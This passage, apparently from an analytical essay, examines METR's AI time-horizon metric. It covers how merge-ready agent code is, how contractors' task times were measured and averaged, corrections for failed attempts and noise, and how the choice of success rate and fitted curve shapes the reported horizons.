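METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand, leaving out attempts in which the agent had found the original author's solution online. They checked whether the central function worked, whether the agent had written adequate tests and documentation, whether the code followed the project's formatting rules, and whether it had other faults that would keep a maintainer from accepting it. None of the 15 was ready to merge into the official version of the program. Four had passed every automatic test, but the agent hadn't written adequate tests for any of them. Three of the four had poor documentation, three broke formatting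 rules, and one had a fault in its central function.

The issues themselves were not unusually hard for AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a time horizon of about an hour. For a model with that horizon, METR's formula with a slope of 0.87 predicts a 44 percent success rate on tasks that take 1.3 hours, close to the 38 percent METR found.

The estimated horizon is much shorter if success means code that is ready to merge. None of the 15 attempts met that standard, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 18 percent. Even at that rate, the same formula would give a horizon of about 14 minutes, less than a quarter of the original. This is a rough calculation for one model, and it assumes that the slope stays the same under holistic scoring.

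Unfinished code can still be useful. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each solution that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole job originally took. Across all 15 solutions, the average was 42 minutes. METR's staff, not the maintainers, made these estimates, and METR calls them very rough.

The study could exaggerate the gap. Both projects are mature and have hundreds of contributors, so they hold code to stricter standards than many other projects do. METR also gave the agent no instructions tailored to each project, and a reminder might have prevented some of the faults, such as missing documentation. But the study could also understate the gap, because METR chose issues for which someone had written many tests, and these may be more clearly defined than most.

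METR saw the agent make partial progress on documentation and the other softer goals. It suggested that AI might be improving at these as quickly as at the core programming, though it still does worse on them. The study covered only one model, so it couldn't compare rates of improvement. Whether AI keeps pace on the softer goals probably depends on how well AI judges can replace automatic checks in training, since good judges would let developers train models on them too.

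METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a March 2026 study of SWE-bench, which similarly found that many solutions that pass the benchmark's tests would not be merged. In August 2025, when the leading models were scoring 70 to 75 percent on SWE-bench Verified, METR already doubted that agents could fully resolve 75 percent of such issues in practice. METR's earlier check of its trend against SWE-bench relied on the same automatic tests, so it does not show whether progress on usable code is also exponential.

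The 18 issues came from METR's randomised trial of developer productivity, in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. Many of the trial's tasks took about an hour, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon, and METR thinks the work needed to make AI code usable helps explain the surprising slowdown. In February 2026, METR reported new data suggesting that more recent models do speed developers up materially, but it no longer considers this kind of trial reliable. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to help with them, so the raw data probably understate the benefit. Many also run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task is hard to interpret. The original slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current models, though METR has no reliable newer figure.

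### Tasks that need judgment

The judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues reported on in November 2026 have no simple definition of success. One of them is designing new evaluations of AI, which is METR's own work, so its staff are well placed to judge the results.

METR's staff found none of the designs useful, yet Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being useful to METR. Either way, the models improved within a year at work that no program can check, but were still not good at it.

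METR had used a test similar to its task of scoring philosophical arguments, and perhaps the same one, in September. Its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before release (METR, 2026) included Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which draws on a collection of arguments that people have rated. A program can presumably compare a model's ratings with theirs, so this kind of test makes judgment easy to measure. But the result is only as good as the ratings, and people often disagree about philosophy. The same evaluation included a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where the score is based on training time.

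Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Part of the difficulty is that a verdict such as "borderline above the bar" has no unit. METR can report that a model has crossed the bar, but it can't calculate a doubling time from that.

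### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the day after METR's report, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates the gap between AI's performance on tests and on real work. He draws on an OpenAI post about research acceleration and Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model, which describe how each company's AI performs on its own staff's work. Naam calculates that, at 80 percent success, METR-style time horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. He credits METR with understanding the problem and working to improve its tests, and does not accuse it of bad faith.

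These ratios compare the companies' figures with Naam's estimates of what METR would have found, not with METR's own measurements. He bases those estimates on each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, this gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes inside the companies. The smaller ratios of 33 and 41 come from matching each company's data to the model it was using. The choice of model therefore changes the gap about fourfold, and the matched figures are the fairer comparison.

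The reconstruction also goes well beyond what METR's first suite could measure. If 50 percent horizons are still four to six times as long as 80 percent ones, an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50 percent horizon of 107 to 160 hours, but the longest task in that suite takes a person 30 hours. If the conversion from benchmark scores to hours breaks down at this level, part of the gap is a conversion error unrelated to real work. Naam lists doubts about the index among the criticisms he answers.

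Even with a perfect conversion, the ratio would mix several differences between METR's tasks and office work. An important one is whose time defines the length of a task. METR mostly times people who are new to the code, while the companies' figures may reflect how long their own experienced staff would need. If they do, the 5-to-18-fold difference METR found between these two groups on its own issues would reduce a 33-fold gap to roughly twofold to sevenfold.

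Some requests at work may also be impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete as written. METR excludes such tasks by having a person succeed at each one at least once. If 15 percent of the requests inside a company were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94 percent of the possible ones to succeed at 80 percent overall. With a slope of 0.87, this would make its 80 percent horizon about five times shorter, although the agent would be no less capable. If more than 20 percent were impossible, it could never reach 80 percent, however short the tasks. Impossible tasks are also among the criticisms Naam answers.

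Any difference that remains after these adjustments would be the effect Witkin and others have in mind, that AI does worse when the goal is unclear and a person decides whether the work is good enough. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do less well on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, which supports them on the direction of the effect. People disagree about how to interpret that gap, and Naam's ratios can't show how much of it comes from untidiness.

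Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which would be a more serious problem for METR than a large but constant gap. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But the chart's doubling time is four months, so it predicts only about one doubling over that period, and an error of a factor of two in a single horizon is not unusual. A few more measurements from OpenAI, taken the same way, would be much better evidence of whether progress on real work is slower.

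## How long do the tasks really take people?

METR states time horizons in human hours, so they depend on the times it assigns to its tasks. If every task took half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would be half as long too, though the agents would be no less capable. The doubling time would stay the same, because halving every value on a logarithmic chart moves the trend line down without changing its slope. The slope would change only if METR's times for long tasks were off by a different factor than its times for short ones.

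### The baseliners and their pay

METR hired contractors to make the timed attempts at HCAST tasks. Kwa and colleagues describe them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin, citing a separate METR paper about HCAST, reports that METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks. Across all of HCAST, 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each.

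METR paid these baseliners $50 to $100 an hour and offered two bonuses. Everyone who completed a task got half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time baseliners had spent on it. The fastest person also got their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. If the average was four hours, someone earning $75 an hour would get $150 for succeeding and another $300 for being the fastest.

METR asked the contractors to finish as quickly as possible. It recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and threw out attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

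METR collected the human results for its other two sets differently. On RE-Bench, people from the same pool had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. They could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores and made the pass mark harder for agents to reach. For SWAA, METR's own employees answered the questions in a web application that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer, because the usual set-up adds a few seconds to tens of seconds to a measurement, far too much for a task that takes a person two seconds.

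People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks but failed much more often at the others. Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes in 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. In an appendix, they give the same number of successes for about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks alone. METR could not use the failed attempts, which make up 49 percent of the first count and 38 percent of the second.

### Averaging the successful times

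METR ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in 90 minutes, another in six hours, and the third gives up after eight. METR would rate the task at three hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. Their arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 3 hours and 45 minutes. METR could instead treat the failed attempt as evidence that the task would take that person more than eight hours. The geometric mean of all three times would then be at least 4 hours and 10 minutes.

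Kwa and colleagues averaged human times using the geometric mean, partly because it predicts AI performance better. Human times for the same task also follow a roughly log-normal distribution, in which a few people take far longer than the rest. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimated that using arithmetic means would raise both the average times and the horizons by about 25 percent.

The geometric mean suits METR's purpose of measuring how difficult a task is. The arithmetic mean is more useful to an employer who wants to know how many paid hours an agent would save, because the employer also pays slow workers for their extra hours. Kwa accepts that METR made judgment calls like this and thinks it was most important to make them consistently.

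### The failed attempts

Ignoring failed attempts has a larger effect, and it also makes horizons too short. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes the problem. Baseliners could drop tasks that were going badly, and in most cases they effectively had to stop after eight hours. If a task takes most people 12 hours, only unusually fast people will finish it in time, and METR will estimate its length from their times alone.

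Kwa and colleagues left the failures out partly because METR would have needed many more attempts at each task to estimate how a person's chance of success grows with time. They also thought many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or interruptions. The pay scheme added to these failures, since a contractor who was stuck could often expect to earn more by making a quick guess and moving on to another task.

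METR accepts that its method underestimates how long tasks take people, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people who attempted them succeeded. Some of those who failed may have done so for reasons that would also defeat a model, such as a task that required a lucky guess. If long tasks take longer than METR estimates, it has underestimated the newest models the most, and has therefore also underestimated the speed of progress.

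Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, as if they were an AI agent. It was about 90 minutes, though it might have been around eight hours, the most METR was willing to pay them for on each task. o3's horizon in the same paper was longer, at 110 minutes. But Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because so many people gave up early, and say it is not directly comparable with the models' horizons.

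A November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler found that taking people's failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. This is probably nearer the upper limit of what METR should correct for, because a person who quit out of boredom after an hour has not shown that the task is hard.

### Recruitment, skill and pay

Witkin, by contrast, mostly objects to the baselines because he thinks the human times are too long, which would make AI look more capable than it is.

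He objects to METR's recruitment because it cannot learn how long tasks take "humans" from about three successful baselines per task, made by people from one social network. He is right that the word is too broad, but it isn't clear whether a better sample would lengthen or shorten the horizon. Kwa concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners, so using them would shorten every horizon. A random sample of working programmers might well be slower, since most of METR's baseliners went to leading universities. The main effect of the narrow recruitment is that an hour on METR's scale means an hour of work by a well-qualified contractor, so anyone comparing an agent with a different group of people has to adjust for that.

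Witkin also objects that METR paid by the hour, so people earned more by working slowly. He considers the bonuses too uncertain to make up for this, because only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. In the four-hour example, an extra hour would earn a baseliner $75 but could cost them the $300 speed bonus. With about three successful baseliners per task, each has a reasonable chance of being the fastest. Working slowly also earns people more only if they have no other paid task to move on to. If Kwa and colleagues are right that people gave up early to reach more profitable tasks, many baseliners had plenty of other tasks. These points make a large effect less likely but don't rule it out. METR could measure it by paying some baseliners a fixed fee for the same tasks.

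Witkin's better evidence comes from METR's review of 50 recordings. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time looking up things they had once known, such as port forwarding (redirecting network traffic). Someone who did this work every day would need less time for both.

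This suggests that the times are too long for a specialist, particularly on short tasks. But if the error were confined to short tasks, it would lengthen the horizons of older, weaker models more than those of newer ones. METR would then have underestimated how fast horizons grew, which would work against Witkin's argument.

Witkin expects the opposite pattern. He argues that everyone takes about the same time on a very short task, but that a specialist might do a long one in a fraction of the baseliner's time. Correcting the time estimates for long tasks would then compress the top of the scale and lengthen the doubling time.

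According to Kwa, METR's tasks range over a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, which is a little over 13 doublings. Suppose the error in these lengths grows steadily from nothing for the shortest tasks to a factor of two for the longest. Correcting it would remove one of the 13 doublings and lengthen a doubling time of seven months to about 7.6 months. If the longest tasks were wrong by a factor of five, the doubling time would become about 8.5 months. Witkin's correction would therefore have to be very large to change the long-run trend much. It could affect the recent trend more, because that trend covers fewer doublings. There are only about six between GPT-4o's 9 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's roughly 12 hours, and removing one would make that doubling time almost a fifth longer.

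### Newcomers and experienced staff

METR's maintainers were many times faster than contractors on issues from METR's own code because they had more context. This is the largest known difference in speed between groups of people. Kwa and colleagues had times from both groups for four of the tasks.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing file | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
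| Correct the weighting in a resampling step | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min |
| One part of a divided issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Write comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |

The times are not perfectly comparable. The contractor who worked on the weighting spent 113 minutes on a solution that still needed changes, so finishing it properly would have taken longer. The contractor who took 69 minutes had a slightly different version of the task.

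Witkin treats these ratios as near-proof that METR's baselines are inflated. He suggests that a task METR rates at five hours might take an engineer with the right background only one. But the extra time varies much less than the ratio. In all four cases, the contractor needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainer. This would fit newcomers spending an hour or more learning the code and then working at a fairly normal speed. With the same extra time, a job that takes a maintainer eight hours would take a contractor between nine and ten, which is less than 20 percent longer. Four comparisons, three of them on five-minute jobs, can't establish this, but they don't justify dividing the length of long tasks by 5 or 18 either.

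Learning a project can also take far longer than an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues point out that junior engineers often need weeks at a company before they contribute anything of value. When work depends on knowing the project, a new hire may still take much longer than an experienced employee, even on tasks that last days.

METR tries to avoid this problem in its suite by writing tasks that need little context. The issues from its own code were ordinary work that METR had not designed to be fair to outsiders, so they probably exaggerate how much context matters in HCAST. METR still concedes on its results page that its figures likely overestimate how long an expert needs, because professionals know much more about the tasks in their daily work than the baseliners knew about METR's.

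METR has not adjusted the figures for this. Instead, it recommends reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could complete in two hours. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't be expected to replace eight hours of work by someone who knows the project well. This reading is sensible, and it agrees with the finding that contractors' times predicted the models' results on METR's code better than maintainers' times did. But readers who see only the chart would have difficulty knowing this, because it doesn't indicate that the hours are those of someone new to the project.

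### Tasks that nobody has timed

METR has no usable human time for some tasks. In the original suite, this was true of 21 HCAST tasks, whose lengths METR estimated from the times for similar tasks and from informal trial runs that had not followed the rules for baselines. Nguyen and Fithian report that TH1.1 uses an expert's estimate instead of a measured time for 29 percent of its tasks, or about 66 of the 228.

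Long tasks are more likely to have only an estimated completion time, which is one reason Cotra gives for distrusting the exact horizons of the latest models. The estimates could be too high or too low. Kwa expects such errors to have little effect on the long-run doubling time because the tasks vary so widely in length. But he passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that if METR has consistently misjudged how long the longer tasks take, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

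In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry estimated the size of the errors in its task lengths. Barry measured how much times vary between people by comparing tasks that several people had completed. About 80 percent of single attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, meaning the average METR would get from a very large number of attempts. Barry also checked METR's estimates on tasks where it had first estimated the length and later timed people who completed them. About 80 percent of the estimates were within a factor of four.

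For a task with a true length of two hours, a single successful attempt could easily take 40 minutes or six hours. Averaging several attempts reduces this error considerably. If the errors are independent, Barry's figures imply that the geometric mean of three successful attempts will be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length 80 percent of the time. Estimates by METR's experts don't get this benefit unless several experts estimate the same task separately, no matter how long each one thinks about it.

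### Why noise lengthens the longest horizons

METR will rate some tasks too long and others too short, but these random errors do not cancel out at the ends of the scale. If a hundred tasks all took eight hours and METR measured each with a random error, the few it rated at 20 hours would all be large overestimates. In a real suite, the tasks rated longest likewise include more overestimates than underestimates.

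A model that succeeds at such a task gets credit for 20 hours of work when it has done eight. Barry expects this to lengthen the 50 percent horizons of the most capable models, which depend most on the longest tasks. The same noise tends to shorten 80 percent horizons, because a model that fails a hard task with too low a rating seems to have failed an easy one.

Barry tried two ways of estimating the size of the effect. The simpler one was to cap every task's length at eight hours. This changes at most 31 tasks, the number in TH1.1 that METR (2026) reports as taking eight hours or more. The cap lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by 10 to 15 percent. Some horizons still stayed above eight hours, which indicates that a few tasks with greatly overestimated times are not the cause of the longest horizons. The cap doesn't correct smaller errors, such as a two-hour task that METR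 rates at six.

The other method, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds more noise to the task lengths because the existing noise can't be removed. Barry added random errors of several sizes to the lengths, made 200 altered data sets for each size, and recalculated the horizons. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 grew as the noise increased. Barry then extended this relationship in the other direction to estimate the horizon with no noise.

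The fitted relationship implies that doubling the existing noise would multiply the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by about 1.57. Removing the noise should therefore divide the horizon by 1.57, reducing it by 36 percent, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. When Barry used only METR's private tasks, the horizon fell by 26 percent, from 7 hours and 11 minutes to 5 hours and 20 minutes. Barry estimates an overall reduction of about 25 to 40 percent with METR's usual curve. Several other curves gave similar horizons after Barry corrected for noise.

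These figures are very uncertain. In the simulations for Claude Opus 4.6, the same added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes raised the horizon by 150 percent. Barry cannot rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent, and warns against relying on the central figure. SIMEX also works only if the trend seen as noise increases continues as noise decreases, which no data can confirm.

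Even a 36 percent reduction would leave the horizon inside METR's confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that reduction equals about two and a half months of progress. But noise made no substantial difference to the 50 percent horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would lower only the last few points on the chart and make the most recent progress look slower.

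### What the errors do to the trend

Barry looked mainly at the horizons of individual models, while ErnestScribbler also estimated how uncertainty in the human times affects the doubling time. The reanalysis accounts for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts, and the tasks whose lengths METR had to estimate because nobody completed them.

The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. This is good evidence, from someone outside METR, for METR's claim that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. Witkin expected the confidence intervals for the human times to be enormous, but including this uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by only 14 percent, which answers part of his criticism.

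Witkin's other statistical point is harder to answer by resampling. The same people completed several tasks, so their errors are not independent, and a bias that all the baseliners shared would not show up as disagreement between them. ErnestScribbler assumed a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people and found that it moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A published horizon of two hours could then correspond to anything from 52 minutes to 4 hours and 36 minutes. Such an error would not change the doubling time if it applied equally to all tasks, but it matters a great deal for judging what an agent can do today.

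The known corrections also partly offset one another. If counting failures raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent and removing noise lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent, applying both would leave that model's horizon between 23 percent lower and 10 percent higher. This is only a rough estimate, because the two analyses use different methods and their effects may overlap. Still, applying only one correction can give a misleading picture of how wrong METR's estimates are.

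ErnestScribbler suggested that stronger baseliners may have done the harder tasks, either because METR gave them those tasks or because only they completed them. If so, a typical baseliner would need longer for the hard tasks than METR's figures suggest, so horizons would have grown faster than METR measured and the true doubling time would be shorter. The available data could not test for this bias, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed. Records of who attempted which task would probably be enough, because METR's baseliners who worked on both easy and hard tasks would make it possible to compare the two groups.

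### Task lengths in TH2

Timing people is harder for TH2 because its tasks are longer. Three successful baselines of a 40-hour task would cost $9,000 in wages at $75 an hour, before any bonuses, and about twice that if half of the attempts failed after a similar amount of work. Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 report covers task lengths in an appendix on "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining", a title that suggests METR again combined estimates with timed attempts. It is harder to know how far to trust the estimates for TH2 than those for the first suite. Barry could check METR's earlier estimates only on tasks that someone had also completed while being timed, and fewer people will do that for longer tasks.

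## Why 50 percent success, and how much depends on the fitted curve?

METR would have to choose a success rate and a curve even if it knew exactly how long every task takes a person. Epoch AI objected in 2025 that an agent that succeeds only 50 percent of the time is useless for much work, and METR does not dispute this. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that some tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to check are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. He also warned that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over. An agent may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complex, and each will take a person longer to fix.

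How useful a 50 percent success rate is depends largely on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose a task takes a person two hours, and they can check an agent's attempt in five minutes. If they let the agent try first and do the task themselves whenever it fails, they spend an average of 65 minutes per task. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is two and a half hours, and they would finish sooner without the agent.

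Comparing the agent to a coin flip is also a little misleading, because GPT-5 succeeded every time at some tasks of about two hours and never at others. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four successes in a row made the 50 percent horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. If success depended only on a task's length and on luck, a 50 percent chance of four successes would require a success rate of 84 percent on each attempt, and METR's formula with a slope of 0.87 would make the horizon almost seven times shorter. Much of the 50 percent therefore reflects which tasks an agent can do. This helps people who give an agent the same kind of job repeatedly, since they can learn which jobs it handles well, but it doesn't help someone with a new task.

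### Why METR uses 50 percent

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has built his own model of METR's data, writes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that METR chose 50 percent because it is the easiest level to estimate robustly.

Errors in the success rate affect the 50 percent horizon least because the curve, plotted against the logarithm of task length, is steepest there and nearly flat close to 100 percent. With a slope of 0.87, an error of two percentage points moves the 50 percent horizon by about 10 percent and the 80 percent horizon by about 15 percent. The 97 percent horizon is 3.6 times as long as the 99 percent horizon, although those success rates also differ by only two points.

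METR also argues that choosing 50 percent hardly affects the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50 percent horizon every 207 days, a difference well within the margin of error. The 80 percent horizons are four to six times shorter, so someone who needs that reliability can use the same trend with a delay of two to two and a half doublings, or 14 to 18 months at the long-run rate. On its results page, METR says it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it has not measured them.

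### The 80 and 99 percent horizons

In METR's formula, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t) raised to the power b, where h is the 50 percent horizon and b is the slope. A success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1. Setting (h/t)^b equal to 4 and solving for t gives the 80 percent horizon:

t = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

For any other success rate p, the fraction 1/4 becomes (1 − p)/p, the odds of failure.

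With GPT-5's 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of 0.87, the 80 percent horizon is about 28 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, reports METR's published figure as 25 minutes. The calculation requires the slope for natural logarithms. Using the 0.6 from METR's July 2025 study, which used base-2 logarithms, would give an 80 percent horizon of only 14 minutes.

At 99 percent, the odds of failure are 1/99, and the same formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 42 seconds. This number is much less reliable than the other two. If the slope is 0.81, which fits the published 25 minutes better, the 99 percent horizon falls to under 30 seconds. METR also has very few tasks of about this length, which falls between the SWAA tasks and most HCAST tasks, so the figure would depend almost entirely on the shape of the curve.

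METR gives similar reasons for not reporting 99 percent horizons. It would need many more tasks, and these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time reliably. The results would also be more sensitive to the method of analysis and to faulty tasks.

Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, while TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total. Even with 300 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 99 percent would fail only about three, and one with a 98 percent rate about six. The tasks need to be diverse because a narrow set could easily omit the kind of problem that would make an agent fail in real use.

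To measure a 99 percent horizon, METR would need a set of tasks in which far fewer than 1 percent were broken, unfair or wrongly scored. If 2 percent were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 98 percent of the time, and METR would estimate every model's 99 percent horizon as zero. People who need this level of reliability are right that METR's chart doesn't show what an agent can do for them, and METR can't fix this by adding a 99 percent line to the chart.

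### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

METR fits one curve with two parameters to all of an agent's results and reads both the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons from it. Kwa points out that an agent could therefore get better at hard tasks, where it succeeds about 20 percent of the time, and end up with a shorter 80 percent horizon, even though it got no worse at any task. This happens because the extra successes flatten the curve.

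In METR's first results for Claude Opus 4.5, the model's 50 percent horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, far longer than GPT-5's, but its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes. METR attributed the gap to a flatter fitted curve, which it said resulted from the model doing unusually well on the longer tasks.

Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, which heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. The penalty for each attempt is the negative logarithm of the probability the curve gave the actual result. For a failure, the penalty is 6.9 if the predicted success rate was 99.9 percent and 0.7 if it was 50 percent. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.9, the curve predicts about one failure in 370 attempts at a one-minute task. If an agent fails more often than that, perhaps through carelessness,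 a flatter curve fits better. With the same horizon and a slope of 0.6, the curve predicts about one failure in 50 attempts.

A flatter curve can raise the 50 percent horizon while lowering the 80 percent horizon. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60 percent of five-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.9, the curve through that point gives a 50 percent horizon of 7.8 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour and 41 minutes. With a flatter slope of 0.6, the 50 percent horizon is 9.8 hours and the 80 percent horizon is 59 minutes. Results on long tasks would normally limit how far the curve can stretch, but METR's first suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

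Barry tested this effect in the March 2026 analysis for METR by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The other results stayed the same. Although the change only improved the model's record, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

If a model can gain three hours of horizon by failing at easy tasks, the method clearly has a fault. But the fault mattered little for most models. Barry found a large reduction in horizon only for Claude Opus 4.6, probably because it was the closest to the end of the task suite.

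### The regularization mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code also made the curves too flat. It used regularization, a common safeguard that penalizes large parameter values so that the curve doesn't follow random noise too closely. METR's penalty grew with the square of the slope, which made the fitted curve somewhat flatter than the one that best fit the results.

According to Barry, the mistake flattened the fitted curves, which lengthened the 50 percent horizons of strong models, because they succeed at most of METR's tasks, and shortened those of weak models, because they fail at most of them. Models in between changed less. The mistake generally lowered 80 percent horizons.

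METR corrected the mistake by giving the data 10,000 times more weight relative to the penalty, so the penalty no longer had any practical effect. The correction reduced the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. It had a larger effect on the 80 percent horizons of earlier models, raising them.

The mistake had understated weak models' horizons and overstated strong models', which made progress look slightly faster than it was. But 20 percent is only about a third of a doubling, or less than six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. The mistake was embarrassing for such a widely cited measure, but it was small compared with METR's confidence intervals.

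### Other curves

Even with the penalty corrected, METR might still be using the wrong kind of curve. Barry tried about ten alternatives. Some assume that an agent always has a small chance of failing, however easy the task. One of these multiplies METR's predicted success rate by 0.995, so the predicted failure rate is never below 1 in 200. Barry took this idea from research on human errors in trivial tasks. Another alternative uses the Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use to describe how long things survive. Others reduce the penalty for confident mistakes or follow the data without assuming a particular formula.

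The simplest alternative keeps METR's formula but gives every agent the same slope. Barry charted the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 under each curve. The values below are approximate, calculated from the noise-corrected horizons Barry listed and the percentage by which the correction changed each one.

| Curve | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's curve | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
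| METR's curve with a minimum failure rate | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes |
| METR's curve with a shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |

Across all the reasonable alternatives, the 50 percent horizons of recent models fell by up to 35 percent, and their 80 percent horizons rose by up to 100 percent. So the published 50 percent horizons of the strongest models are probably somewhat too long, and their 80 percent horizons too short. Even a 35 percent reduction would leave Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at nearly eight hours, well inside METR's confidence interval. Barry concluded that the choice of tasks created more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

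Barry compared the curves by testing how well each one predicted results left out of the fit. For each agent and each family of tasks, Barry fitted the curve to the agent's results on all the other families, then used it to predict the results on that one. Barry scored the predictions in two ways, and the shared slope did best on both. The Weibull curve and most versions of METR's curve did about equally well.

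Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this result in October 2026 with a broader test. A shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of prediction error. The exception measured the accuracy of horizons near 50 percent with every task weighted equally.

A shared slope probably does better because METR has too little data to estimate a separate one for each agent. With a couple of hundred tasks, a few odd results can change an agent's slope considerably, and this noise outweighs any real differences between agents. Kwa would prefer a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, for measuring high success rates, but METR had too few tasks to fit the extra parameters. METR also wanted a method that was easy to understand and quick to run, since reproducing its results takes about 300,000 curve fits.

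Barry fitted a separate spline to each agent, which did not improve on the shared slope. But Nguyen and Fithian fitted a single spline to all the agents together, which allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with task length. Their fit was better than the shared slope's in all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the change matters less for the newest models.

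These results weaken METR's argument that the trend is the same at 80 percent. If all agents have the same slope, the 80 percent horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50 percent horizon, so the two must double at the same rate. METR fits a separate slope for each agent, so the rates could have differed. The nearly identical doubling times therefore show that the estimated slopes did not steadily rise or fall between 2019 and 2025, but they are not a second measurement of progress. An independent check would need enough tasks near each agent's 80 percent horizon to count its successes there directly.

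### Are 80 percent horizons ten times too long?

Jonas Moss (2026) made the most serious criticism of the 80 percent figures in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, arguing that they overstate what AI can do by roughly a factor of ten.

Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. Moss fitted a model in which a task's difficulty depends on its length and on a random amount specific to that task. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

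Because of this variation, an "80 percent horizon" can mean two things. What Moss calls the typical horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of average difficulty. The marginal horizon is the length at which it would complete 80 percent of randomly chosen tasks. The two agree at 50 percent, where unusually easy and unusually hard tasks balance out. At 80 percent they differ, because the agent's success rate on an average task is already high, so harder tasks lower it much more than easier ones raise it.

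For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. METR's published estimate was 15 minutes. Moss thought METR was measuring something close to the typical horizon, although people who want to know how an agent will do on a random task need the marginal one.

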